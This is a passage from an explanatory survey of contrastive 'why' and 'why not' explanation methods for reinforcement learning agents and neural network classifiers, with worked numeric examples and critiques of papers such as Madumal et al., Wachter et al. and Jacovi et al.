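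The answer also includes just enough disadvantages to show why every listed advantage is needed. To find them, the program drops the smallest listed advantage and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remaining advantages. Here the lower hazard is the only listed advantage, so nothing remains and any one disadvantage is enough. The program picks the larger one, time. The full answer is that the robot went left because it would meet less ice, although the route takes longer. This leaves out the lower chance of reaching the goal, which some people would care about most.

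This rule fixes a fault in the SemaFORR robot's answer, which included only Greedy (9 points for the chosen action) and Explorer (10 points for the foil). Since 9 doesn't outweigh 10, the answer would now also have to include ElbowRoom or Convey. If an action is better in every respect, both lists are empty, so the program needs a sentence for that case or the person will see a blank.

Juozapaitis and colleagues consider the earlier method of Khan and colleagues stricter than necessary. It assumes the worst about everything left out, which makes explanations longer, and it ignores what the agent predicted for the foil. The robot's case supports this, since Khan's method needed two items and theirs needs only one advantage, with a disadvantage added for balance.

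The separate Q-values are useful only if they are all based on the same future actions. An older method, HRA, learned the Q-value for each type of reward as though the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that type alone. In a small grid task, this made an agent standing right below a treasure walk into a wall again and again. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, but after hitting the wall the agent could still take the treasure later or go and collect gold. Hitting the wall therefore had about the same treasure value as taking the treasure and a higher gold value, so its total was higher, although the agent never collected either.

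The researchers' own version first finds the action with the highest total value, then updates the value for every reward type, assuming the agent will take that action. They prove that a table learned this way converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each type, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the grid task, a neural-network version also came very close to the correct values. Another version reliably landed a simulated spacecraft, with separate rewards for crashing, fuel and several aspects of a steady descent. These were case studies for experts, without tests on other users.

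Someone still has to divide the reward into meaningful types. A game whose only reward is 1 for a win leaves little to divide. Users also can't tell from a hazard value of −6 whether it reflects three predicted steps on ice or a single bad crash, or where these would happen.

### Keeping a record of expected visits

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, keep the places instead of the types. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a map, H, of the states it expects to visit and the actions it expects to take there. Each Q-value has its own map, and each learning step updates both:

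new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + α × [1 at (s, a) + γ × H(s′, best action in s′) − old H(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning rule with a visit in place of the reward. For example, the bank's lending agent approved a loan, earned a fee of 1, and arrived in a missed-payment state worth −4, which moved its Q-value for approving from 0 to −1.3. Suppose the −4 is the cost of writing off the loan, after which the episode ends. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the map for approving holds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the approval and 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 for the write-off. Multiplying each value by its reward and adding the results gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × (−4) = −1.3, the same as the Q-value. With the map, an applicant who asks why the agent expects a loss can learn about the missed payment.

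Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-value always agree in this way if both tables start at zero. To compare two actions, a program subtracts one action's map from the other's. For the robot, the difference would show which patches of ice lie on the right-hand route, but explaining how one event causes the next would require a causal model of the task. In the taxi task, the maps showed that the best and second-best actions sometimes belonged to two equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

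Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can recover this information from the Q-values after training. In their example, an agent can go up or down, and both routes lead to a reward of 2. The value of the starting state is 2 in either case, so you can't tell from it which route the agent will take.

The example shows less than the paper claims, because it depends on a tie between two policies, and the tie disappears once someone asks about a particular action. If the question is about going up, anyone with the other Q-values and a model of the task can follow the agent's preferred actions after that move and count the visits. Khan's program calculates visits for a finished policy in much the same way.

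A broader version of the argument works better because it doesn't need a tie. A Q-value is a single sum, and many combinations of visits give the same sum. The robot's 3 for going left could come from a 70% chance of reaching the goal with a little ice, or from a lower chance with no ice. So we can't work out the expected future from the Q-value alone. We also can't use a model of the task to recover what the agent experienced during training, which may differ from what would happen now. The map records that experience, which is the main reason to store the map while the agent learns.

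The results were clearest for agents that used tables. In the blackjack and pole-balancing tasks, multiplying the maps by the rewards gave back the Q-values, apart from rounding errors in pole-balancing. In deep Q-learning, one neural network estimates the Q-values and a second estimates the map. The proof no longer applies, because the networks start from random numbers instead of zero. The comparisons for the taxi were noticeably fuzzier. The researchers still judged the agent's intentions to be similar to those found with tables, but they support this with pictures and give no measure of error.

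Checking the totals would not be enough for a network, because many maps give the same Q-value and a network's map could add up correctly while showing the wrong places. A table avoids this problem because its map records the same updates that produced the Q-value, but tables grow quickly. The taxi's 500 states and six actions make 3,000 pairs, and mapping all 3,000 pairs for each one would take 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a smaller set of human concepts instead, such as a pinned knight in chess. Someone would again have to choose those concepts, as with Hayes and Shah's predicates.

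### Drawing up the roster again

Merhout and Inclezan's 2026 hospital roster program answers the same kind of question without learning. They call their agent "policy-aware", where a policy is a norm the agent should respect, such as not leaving a shift short-staffed. The user picks a question from a template, and the program turns it into a constraint. If the user asks why a nurse was given a shift, the program forbids that assignment, and if the user asks why she wasn't, the program requires it. The program then draws up the roster again and reports the rules that the new roster breaks.

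One question was why a nurse called Zelda had Saturday 3 February off. When the program made a new roster without that day off, it broke the rule that her first weekly day off should be a Saturday, so the program gave that rule as the reason. The roster itself is the outcome, so the program doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour.

The second example went less well. The user asked why Howard didn't work the day shift on 8 February. The program searched for the best schedule in which he did, but it hadn't finished after five seconds, so it used the latest one it had found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, worked a night instead of the day shift she preferred. The program's answer was that all possible schedules would violate the agent's policies, though other schedules might violate different ones.

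An unfinished search can't support a claim about all possible schedules. There may be a roster in which Howard works the day shift and nobody loses anything, in which case the true answer would be that the choice was arbitrary. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information about Howard's case and three about Zelda's.

### How well does the model know the other road?

All of these answers depend on an estimate of something that didn't happen. The estimate tends to be worst for the most interesting questions, because a learning agent gathers most of its experience from the actions it prefers. Suppose an agent with four actions picks one at random on 10% of its moves. It then tries each action it doesn't favour about 2.5% of the time. A foil of three such actions in a row would come up about once in 64,000 attempts, so a model learned from the agent's experience would probably have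 to predict that sequence without any example of it.

Small errors also build up along a simulated path. If the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten steps of a ten-step path right only about 60% of the time. Some of the differences the program reports between two such paths may therefore come from the model's mistakes.

A model built from plentiful data can still be wrong because of who the data came from. The course adviser's probabilities came from students who had taken the courses, many of whom had presumably chosen ones they expected to pass. Including earlier grades in the state corrects for some of this, but not for students' interest in the subject. A student steered towards an unfamiliar course may therefore do worse than the program predicts. The roster program doesn't have this problem, but it accounts only for consequences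 that someone has given a penalty.

When a model is wrong, it matters whether the agent used it to decide. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past experience. Both held cards totalling 7 while the dealer showed a 5. Taking one more card can't take a hand of 7 over 21, but the second agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after a hit, so the agent tended to stop too early. The map predicted the game poorly but correctly explained the agent's choice, because the same experience had produced the agent's Q-values. An accurate simulation would have given a better prediction but would not have explained the agent's caution.

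An engineer can therefore learn from comparing the two. If the map shows the agent going bust far more often than the simulation does, the training data are worth checking. But the two can also disagree when nothing is wrong. In the pole-balancing task, the simulation produced the same path every time because the task has no randomness, while the map was spread over many states. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent seeing only rounded values for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle, so it could not tell which of several paths it was on.

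## How does a causal model of the task answer why and why not?

A map of expected visits can show that a robot is expected to cross ice and later reach its goal, but not whether one event leads to the other. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) represents such links in an action influence model, a graph of causes and effects in the task. This is the kind of structural causal model Miller used to define contrast, except that every arrow is labelled with an action.

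The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy their opponents'. The agent has four actions, and the graph has nine variables. A "build supply depot" arrow runs from the number of workers to the number of depots, and a "build barracks" arrow leads to the number of barracks. "Train" arrows run from depots and barracks to the size of the army, and "attack" arrows run from the army to the two goals that earn rewards, enemy units destroyed and enemy buildings destroyed. The other three variables are the enemy's location and the health and location of the agent's own units.

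A person draws the causal model's arrows, and a program learns the equations while the agent trains. Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. When the agent builds a depot, the program uses that step to improve only the depot equation for that action.

Suppose the program learns that after training, the army's size is 6 × depots + 4 × barracks. With one depot and two barracks, the army would reach 14. One more depot would raise this to 20, and one more barracks would raise it to 18. But this made-up equation also predicts an army of 18 with three depots and no barracks, which is impossible because the agent can't train marines without barracks. Madumal and colleagues used linear equations like this one for StarCraft and acknowledge that linearity is a strong assumption.

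### Following the arrows

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the goals. The chain runs from depots to the army to destroyed units and buildings. Long chains would overwhelm people, so the program keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the goals, and the goals themselves. From a chain of six variables, it would drop the second, third and fourth. The depot chain is short enough to keep whole, so the program answers that more depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more of the enemy.

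For a why-not question, the program builds a second chain for the foil and compares the two. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The foil's chain runs from barracks through the army to the same two goals.

| | Actual values | Values for the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
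| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the program keeps that and discards the rest. Its answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable because having more depots serves the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

The source of the 3 is unclear. Under the formal definition, the program keeps everything before the foil action at its current value and calculates the action's effects. Building barracks should then change the number of barracks, but the table shows 2 in both columns. The example better fits the paper's informal description, in which the second column gives the conditions under which the agent would choose the foil. On that reading, the agent would have built barracks if it had had three depots, which is a changed-input answer. The user can't learn this from the printed sentence because it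 leaves out both numbers.

The sentence also mentions goals that both actions serve, which Lipton's difference condition would exclude. Madumal and colleagues keep them because psychologists have found that people explain actions mainly by their goals. Mentioning shared goals is reasonable when answering "why?", but someone who asked "why not barracks?" still doesn't know why depots serve the goal better.

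### Can the equations predict the agent?

Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program uses each equation to calculate the next value of its variable, finds the equation that gives the largest change, and predicts the action attached to that equation. This assumes that a good agent takes the action with the biggest effect.

They tried three types of equation in six tasks. The table shows the simplest type, linear equations, and the most complex, small neural networks. Decision trees, the third type, were the most accurate only in the taxi task, at 74.2%.

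| Task | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, network | Training time, linear (seconds) | Training time, network (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 83.8% | 86.0% | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 69.7% | 69.6% | 0.020 | 0.32 |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 67.9% | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 68.4% | 72.1% | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| Walking on two legs | 56.9% | 56.7% | 0.010 | 0.41 |
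| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 91.4% | 0.144 | 3.33 |

The equations took almost no time to train, and neural networks were rarely worth the extra time. Accuracy was high in StarCraft, where the causal structure is clear, and poor for the walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle properly. These percentages are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how often a program would be right if it always named the agent's most common action.

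Some of the errors may occur because the prediction rule counts the size of a change but not its direction, so an action that would wreck the spacecraft can score as high as one that would save it. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) also criticises the equations for predicting actions poorly. But an equation can correctly describe what an action does and still poorly predict which action the agent will choose.

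The method has been tested with people more than most. Of the thirteen methods reviewed in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), it was one of only three that offered both contrastive answers and evidence about users. That evidence came from a study in which 120 people watched the StarCraft agent.

### What an action makes possible

Madumal and colleagues next looked at how people explain an agent's behavior. Thirty participants watched StarCraft agents and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behavior. Participants mentioned actions and features of the game most often, and the third most common element was something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so it could then train soldiers.

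Psychologists call it an opportunity chain when one event enables a second, and the second causes a third. For example, water from a storm freezes overnight, and the next day someone slips on the ice. The storm made the fall possible without directly causing it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds such chains to the answers to "why" and "why not" questions. It uses the term "distal action" for a later action that the present one enables.

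In the new method, a decision tree imitates the agent's policy, the hand-drawn graph links actions to goals, and a small recurrent neural network (which reads a sequence one step at a time) predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. The explanation includes the distal action only if it lies on the present action's causal chain.

To answer a "why" question, the program takes the tests on the tree's path and keeps those whose variables also appear on the causal chain. For example, if the agent built a depot, the path tests the size of the army and the number of barracks. Barracks aren't on the chain from depots to the goals, so the answer includes only the army's size and the goals.

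For a why-not question, the program moves a value just past one of the tree's thresholds and checks whether the tree now gives the foil. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot. The tree tests whether there are more than two barracks, so the program changes the number to 1.99, and the tree then chooses to build barracks. Barracks come in whole numbers, so this result means that the agent would have built another if it had only two.

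A full distal answer to why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks is that the army is below its optimal size of 18, so training a marine is more desirable because it enables an attack, and the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. This answer adds the attack, which the earlier answers left out. The number is more doubtful, since the paper doesn't show how it arrived at 18. According to the paper, the army had 10 units, and the tree would have chosen barracks if the army had only 5. So the agent trained a marine because its army was already large enough, not because it was too small.

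The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations in all six tasks. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 88.7% for the car on the hill and from 94.7% to 97.4% in StarCraft, though only from 72.1% to 72.8% for the spacecraft. These figures don't cover the recurrent network's predictions of later actions. When 90 people predicted or chose actions in three scenarios, the distal answers were clearly better than the earlier causal ones only in the scenario where the person and the agent built something together (81% correct against 50%).

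To keep the tree readable, the researchers allowed it only as many leaves as there are actions. This limit improved the score in StarCraft, where an unlimited tree scored 86.0%. But a tree with one leaf per action can contain only one set of reasons for each action. The delivery robot that goes to its depot when it carries a parcel or when its battery is low has two actions but would need three leaves.

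### A good idea, or the agent's reason?

Madumal and colleagues introduced the tree to address a problem they had identified in their first method. The equations in that method describe the environment rather than the policy, so its answers explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. In Miller's terms, they are justifications. A StarCraft agent may build depots because of a quirk in its training, and the graph would still produce a sensible explanation about armies.

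The tree only partly solves this problem. It imitates what the agent does and gets more than a quarter of the spacecraft's actions wrong. The program then uses the graph to remove any test that isn't on the causal chain. This can help when the tree has picked up a coincidence, like the window next to the square that the delivery agent avoided. But if the tree needs the number of barracks to predict when the agent builds a depot, the agent's choice may depend on barracks. The program would hide that test because it makes no sense according to the graph, though an engineer looking for bad habits needs to see such tests.

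In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed and Goldman (2022) instead apply causal models to the computation that produces the policy. In one of their graphs, the variables are the rewards, the probabilities of moving between states, the values of states and the choice of action. The equations are the ones a planner solves to find the best policy. To find out whether a reward caused a choice, a program changes the reward and solves the equations again.

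For the robot at the fork, suppose that changing a reward doesn't change how often each event occurs on each route. Without the penalty for ice, the robot would go right, so that penalty is a cause of its going left. Without the penalty for time, it would still go left, because left would be worth 6 and right 2. But if the penalty for time were tripled, left would be worth −3 and right −1, and the robot would go right. Whether a reward counts as a cause therefore depends on which other values the program is allowed to try.

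For an agent that plans this way, the graph represents the agent's own computation, including reasons that a person drawing a graph of the task might never think of. But the method needs the task's probabilities and rewards, and a Q-learning agent never solved those equations.

### Learning the graph

Madumal and colleagues call the need for a hand-drawn graph a weakness, but argue that people can specify the direction of causes much more easily than the equations, and that one can then check the graph against data. They regard drawing the graph as a separate problem from explaining with it, but concede that drawing it by hand may be infeasible in larger tasks. Saulières also names the hand-crafted model as the method's shortcoming.

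In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) describe a program that learns the causal graph from the agent's experience. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if the second still depends on the first when all the other inputs are held fixed. Neural networks then learn how much each arrow matters under each action, including continuous actions. To explain a real or hypothetical action, the program simulates several steps and traces the arrows to the rewards. In a simple environment where the researchers knew the true graph, the program identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. When it used only the networks' weights, without the test for arrows, it identified 90.0%.

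Yu and colleagues also tried a StarCraft task in which the agent had to produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. The learned graph correctly showed that depots make barracks possible and limit the number of marines. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. They conclude that the agent hadn't tried building workers often enough to reveal the connection.

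The missing arrow is a mistake about the game, but it may be the best answer to "why didn't you build more workers?" The agent trained partly on experience simulated with this same model, in which workers brought in no money. A graph drawn by an experienced player would include the arrow, and the program could cite an income that the agent had never learned about. But the policy is a separate neural network, so even the graph without the arrow shows what the agent learned from rather than how it picks each action.

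Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to labelling the arrows with actions. In a game with many units, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is always there, because attacking is all those units can do, so a viewer learns nothing from it. Their graphs instead link quantities such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy units. For each pair, a program estimates how much raising one would change the other, with everything else the same, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign.

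This takes half a second for 14 variables in a small strategy game, while two standard methods based on independence tests took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds. Predictions from the graph matched the agent's action 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. For balancing a pole, the ordinary tree did better, at 94.1% against 91.4%. Without action labels, someone has to work out which action each change in numbers corresponds to, so the graph is better suited to questions about strategy than to questions like "why did you build a depot rather than barracks?"

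Learned arrows can also be false. Two quantities may rise together only because both tend to rise late in a game, so Zhang and colleagues included elapsed time among the variables. This controls for one common cause. Experts still choose the variables, as they do for Yu and colleagues' method, and any common cause they leave out could still produce a false arrow. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not accounts of its internal reasoning.

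Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, need no graph, only a name for each source of reward, such as "stairs". Alongside the agent, they train one model per source to estimate how strongly that source influences each state. When someone asks why the agent didn't go up, a program simulates that route and may answer that it passes closer to the stairs. Each model assumes that the agent will head for that model's source of reward, the same assumption that made the HRA agent walk into a wall. The assumption doesn't affect the agent's actions here, but it means that a high value for "stairs" shows that the agent could easily reach them, not that it would probably fall.

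All these methods except Nashed and Goldman's learn mainly from what the agent happens to do. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make random changes to a trained agent's actions and measure how the total reward changes. They use the results to learn a small causal model that responds to such changes roughly as the full system does. They used it to find biases and failures in agents that control a pendulum or play table tennis with a robot arm. The model predicts the total reward, so it can help explain why an agent succeeds or fails over a whole run, but it doesn't directly compare one action with a named alternative.

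## How are the two questions put to a neural network?

The trees and causal graphs described so far mostly stand beside a neural network and imitate it in terms that people chose. Another approach starts from the network's own scores. Suppose the last step of a network computes scores for two outputs, P and Q, from two numbers, a and b:

score for P = 2a + b

score for Q = 2a − b

If a is 3 and b is 1, P scores 2a + b = 7 and Q scores 2a − b = 5, so the network outputs P. The answer to "why P?" should mostly cite a, which supplied 6 of P's 7 points. The question "why P rather than Q?" is about the gap between the scores, which is (2a + b) − (2a − b) = 2b = 2. The a terms cancel, so the gap is due entirely to b and would still be 2 if a were 100.

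The same subtraction gave a readable answer for the email sorter because each term corresponded to a word. In a real network, a and b are unnamed internal numbers that depend on thousands of pixels or words. Knowing that b determined the result doesn't help until we know what in the picture or text b depends on. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers proposed four ways to find this out, and later methods still build on them.

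### The nearest input with another output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that people affected by an automated decision should get changed-input answers, because these don't require anyone to describe the inside of the model. Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the training examples. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. It looks for the altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

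λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered input, y′ is the output the person asked about, and d is the distance between the altered input and the original input x. The number λ sets how heavily missing y′ counts relative to moving away from x. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. A network's output usually varies smoothly with its input, so at each step the program can calculate whether to raise or lower each feature.

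In the two-number example, changing a alone never changes the output to Q, but the output becomes Q as soon as b falls below 0. The nearest input with output Q therefore has a at 3 and b just under 0. The search identifies b as the number to change without subtracting one score from the other.

The result depends on how distance is measured, as it did for decision trees. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the median, and then adding up these values. They compared this with other distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network predicted −0.77 for one black student, where 0 is average, and the program searched for the nearest input that would get 0.

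| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (the actual student) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, divided by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first answer requires a grade average outside the usual four-point scale. Exam scores vary far more than grade averages, and this distance does not adjust for that. The last answer leaves the grade average unchanged, which makes it easier to read. Squaring favours many small changes over one large one, since two changes of 1 add 2 to the distance and a single change of 2 adds 4. With absolute differences, both add 2, so spreading the change over several inputs does not reduce the distance.

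The program stored race as 0 or 1, but the first search set it to −0.3, so the researchers had to restrict it to those two values.

These answers showed that the network used race. Some answers for white students changed only the exam score, but that doesn't show that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students. A changed-input answer gives just one change that would alter the prediction, and another answer for the same person might involve race.

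The search also treats the features as independent. In a second test, on a network that predicts diabetes risk, the search found that one woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her glucose were 158.3 and her insulin 160.5. The network has no information about whether a body could have that combination. Wachter and colleagues accept this because one use of such answers is to help people spot errors in the data held about them, but they concede that a doctor choosing a treatment might need a causal model.

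### A change nobody can see

A person can easily see what has changed in a list of three features. But when the input is a photograph, the nearest input that produces a different output may look identical to the original. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example and have mostly studied it as a way to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples are counterfactuals, since each is the original input with the smallest change that alters the output.

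Suppose, for example, that P leads Q by 2 on a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing any pixel by 0.1 in the right direction narrows the gap by 0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.02 would therefore close the gap without anyone noticing. Turning 400 mid-grey pixels black or white would also close it, but the change would be obvious.

| Change | Squared distance | Absolute distance |
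|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each | 4 | 200 |
| 400 pixels by 0.5 each | 100 | 200 |

Squared distance strongly favours the invisible change. Absolute distance is the same for both changes, so using it removes the preference but doesn't rule out the invisible change. A person would also learn no more about the difference between P and Q from 400 scattered specks than from the invisible change.

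The invisible change is still a true answer, because the network would have output Q. An engineer may want to know that the network is so fragile, but someone who asked why it labeled a bird as one kind rather than another learns nothing about the features that distinguish the two. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they are close to the original but not possible as real images. In 2017 they wrote that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable as explanations until researchers could describe that space better.

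### What a picture lacks

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) tackled the problem by limiting what the search may change and penalising unrealistic results. They borrowed the ideas of pertinent positives and pertinent negatives from medicine. A pertinent positive is something whose presence is enough for a diagnosis, while a pertinent negative is something that must be absent. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum (the pertinent negatives) points to flu.

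To find a pertinent negative in a picture x, the program looks for an addition δ, confined to blank parts of the picture, that makes this sum as small as possible:

c × f(x + δ) + β × (sum of |δ|) + (sum of δ²) + γ × ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖²

- The first term measures how far the original class is still ahead. It is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin, κ.
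- The next two terms keep the addition sparse and small.
- The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a second network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and other pictures badly. The squared difference between a picture and its rebuilt copy is therefore a rough measure of how little it looks like a digit.

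The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each term. A similar search finds pertinent positives, where δ is a part of the original picture that the network still assigns to the original class, even on its own against a blank background.

When a network identified a handwritten 3, for example, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the 3 into a 5. The additions found without the autoencoder also changed the class, but their strokes were often faint. The line that turned a 4 into a 9 was much more pronounced with the autoencoder. Dhurandhar and colleagues show this difference in sample pictures but don't measure it. They left the autoencoder out when they explained a network that classified brain scans, because they had too few scans to train one.

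Because this search can only add, it will miss some good answers, such as turning a written 8 into a 3 by erasing the strokes on the left. It also uses the nearest class as the foil. To use a named foil instead, a programmer could replace "the highest score of any other class" with the score of that class.

A pertinent positive is a weaker answer to "why?" than a tree's abductive explanation, because it shows only that the output stays the same when the rest of the picture is blank, not that it would stay the same whatever the rest contained.

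Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained the ratings of a network that classed invoices as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but involved a risky type of goods. Its pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties, because being listed would have raised the rating to high. The program moved the invoice towards high risk rather than low because high was nearer.

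Experts reviewed the explanations of 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives. They accepted 88.2% of the explanations from the better of two rival methods, which identify features that count in favour of the class. The pertinent positives' lead over that method is equivalent to about one invoice in 45. The experts judged whether an explanation suited the rating, so they could have accepted a sensible justification even if the network had used something else.

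The researchers also report that every pertinent negative changed the class and every pertinent positive preserved it. The search is designed to find answers that meet these conditions, so this result shows that the search succeeded but doesn't show that the answers are informative.

### Which part of the picture?

Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, mark the part of the picture that matters without changing the picture. Many image networks pass a picture through layers of filters, and the last of these layers produces a set of maps, each showing where some pattern occurs. To answer "why P?", Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for P would rise if each map were slightly stronger. It weights each map by the result, adds the maps together, and lays the sum over the picture in colour.

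*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) keeps this procedure but replaces the score for P with the loss that training would try to reduce if the correct label were Q. For a classifier, this loss is the negative logarithm of Q's probability. Its gradient, meaning how fast the loss changes with each internal number, shows what in the network keeps it from outputting Q for this picture.

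The two-number example shows why this gives a contrast. A gap of 2 gives P a probability of about 88%. The gradient of the loss is 0 for a and 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 for b, so the explanation leaves out a. With more than two classes, the gradient combines comparisons of Q with every other class, each weighted by that class's probability. This hardly matters when P has a probability of 99%. But if P has 50%, Q has 5% and a third class has 45%, nearly half of the weight goes to comparing Q with the third class, although the question was only about P and Q.

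In the paper's main example, a network recognises a spoonbill. For "why spoonbill?", Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body shape and colour. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the new method highlights the neck, because a flamingo has a longer, S-shaped one. For "why convertible, rather than coupé?", it highlights the car's roof.

A far-fetched foil gives a less useful answer. One of the networks could name 1,000 kinds of object, so a picture of a bull-mastiff had 999 possible foils. For most of them, such as a minibus or a golf ball, the map highlighted the dog's face. When the foil was a boxer, it highlighted only the snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues also used the fact as its own foil, to ask why the network wasn't completely sure of "bull-mastiff". The map then highlighted a cat in the same picture.

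The method can also explain a numerical output. Another network rated the quality of a compressed photograph of a lighthouse at 0.58 out of 1. For the question "Why not 0.75?", the method marked distortions in the lighthouse. For "Why not 1?", it also marked the cliff and parts of the sky. In this case, the loss is the squared difference between the actual rating and the foil.

A heat map shows where the difference lies but not what it is, so the viewer has to know that flamingos have longer necks. An altered picture would show the longer neck. The paper supports its maps with examples but doesn't test them by changing the highlighted region and checking whether the output moves towards the foil. Such tests matter because a plausible map can be unrelated to what the network learned. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents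 via Generative Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which some heat-map methods gave the same results after researchers randomised the network's weights.

### The direction between two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, isolate the contrast inside the network. Just before its last step, a classifier has turned the input into a list of numbers, h. It computes each class's logit by multiplying these numbers by that class's weights and adding up the results. The difference between the weights for P and Q, written u, is the only direction in which a change to h alters the gap between them. The method keeps the part of h that lies along u and discards the rest:

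C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] × u

In the two-number example, h is (3, 1), the weights for P are (2, 1) and those for Q are (2, −1). That makes u = (0, 2), u · h = 2 and u · u = 4, so C(h) = (2/4) × (0, 2) = (0, 1). This replaces the 3 with 0 and leaves the 1 unchanged. P now scores 1 and Q scores −1, so the gap is still 2.

To connect this with the input, the researchers hide a word, or remove a concept such as gender from h, and measure how much P's share of the combined probability of P and Q changes. In the two-number example, P's share is 88%. Setting b to 0 would lower it by 38 percentage points, to 50%, and setting a to 0 would not change it.

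The projection preserves the gap between the two logits, so this measure is the same with or without it. To rank words, it would be enough to hide each one and see how the gap changes. But the projection also shows how much of the network's internal representation of the input is unrelated to the contrast.

The most informative results came from a network that reads short biographies and assigns each person one of 27 professions. Only 9% of the paralegals in the data were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. When Jacovi and colleagues removed gender from h, the largest effect, 0.804 out of a maximum of 1, was on the choice of paralegal over attorney. The next largest was 0.225, for professor over teacher. In another test, they hid names and pronouns in biographies that the network had classified as paralegals'. Paralegal's share fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points against attorney,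 1.2 against accountant and 0.02 against composer. An answer to "why paralegal?" that listed names and pronouns among the reasons would be true, but it wouldn't show that they mattered mainly for choosing paralegal over attorney.

A second network decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such networks tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences use the same words. In the tests, this tendency helped the network choose "follows" over "neither" (0.433) but had almost no effect on the choice of "follows" over "contradicts" (0.006). The researchers checked their method by planting marker words tied to particular classes in the training data, and the method identified these words. This is stronger evidence than agreement with experts because the researchers knew what the network had been given to learn from.

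The method is exact only for the last layer. It removes only the traces of a concept that a weighted sum can detect, so the concept may have influenced an earlier layer in a more complicated way. If removing gender changes nothing, we know only that the last layer did not use it.

### When states are pixels

A policy can be treated as a classifier that assigns an action to each state, so these methods also apply to learning agents. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes deep Q-networks, in which each output is the Q-value of one action. The question "why left rather than right?" is therefore about the difference between two outputs.

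Hayes and Shah could describe a pole-balancing network with predicates because its input was a few numbers, and "the pole leans left" is a test on one of them. When an agent plays a game from the screen, "an enemy is above me" can't be tested on any one pixel, so a programmer would need a second program to find enemies in the picture. That program could make mistakes, and might pick out things the agent's network ignores.

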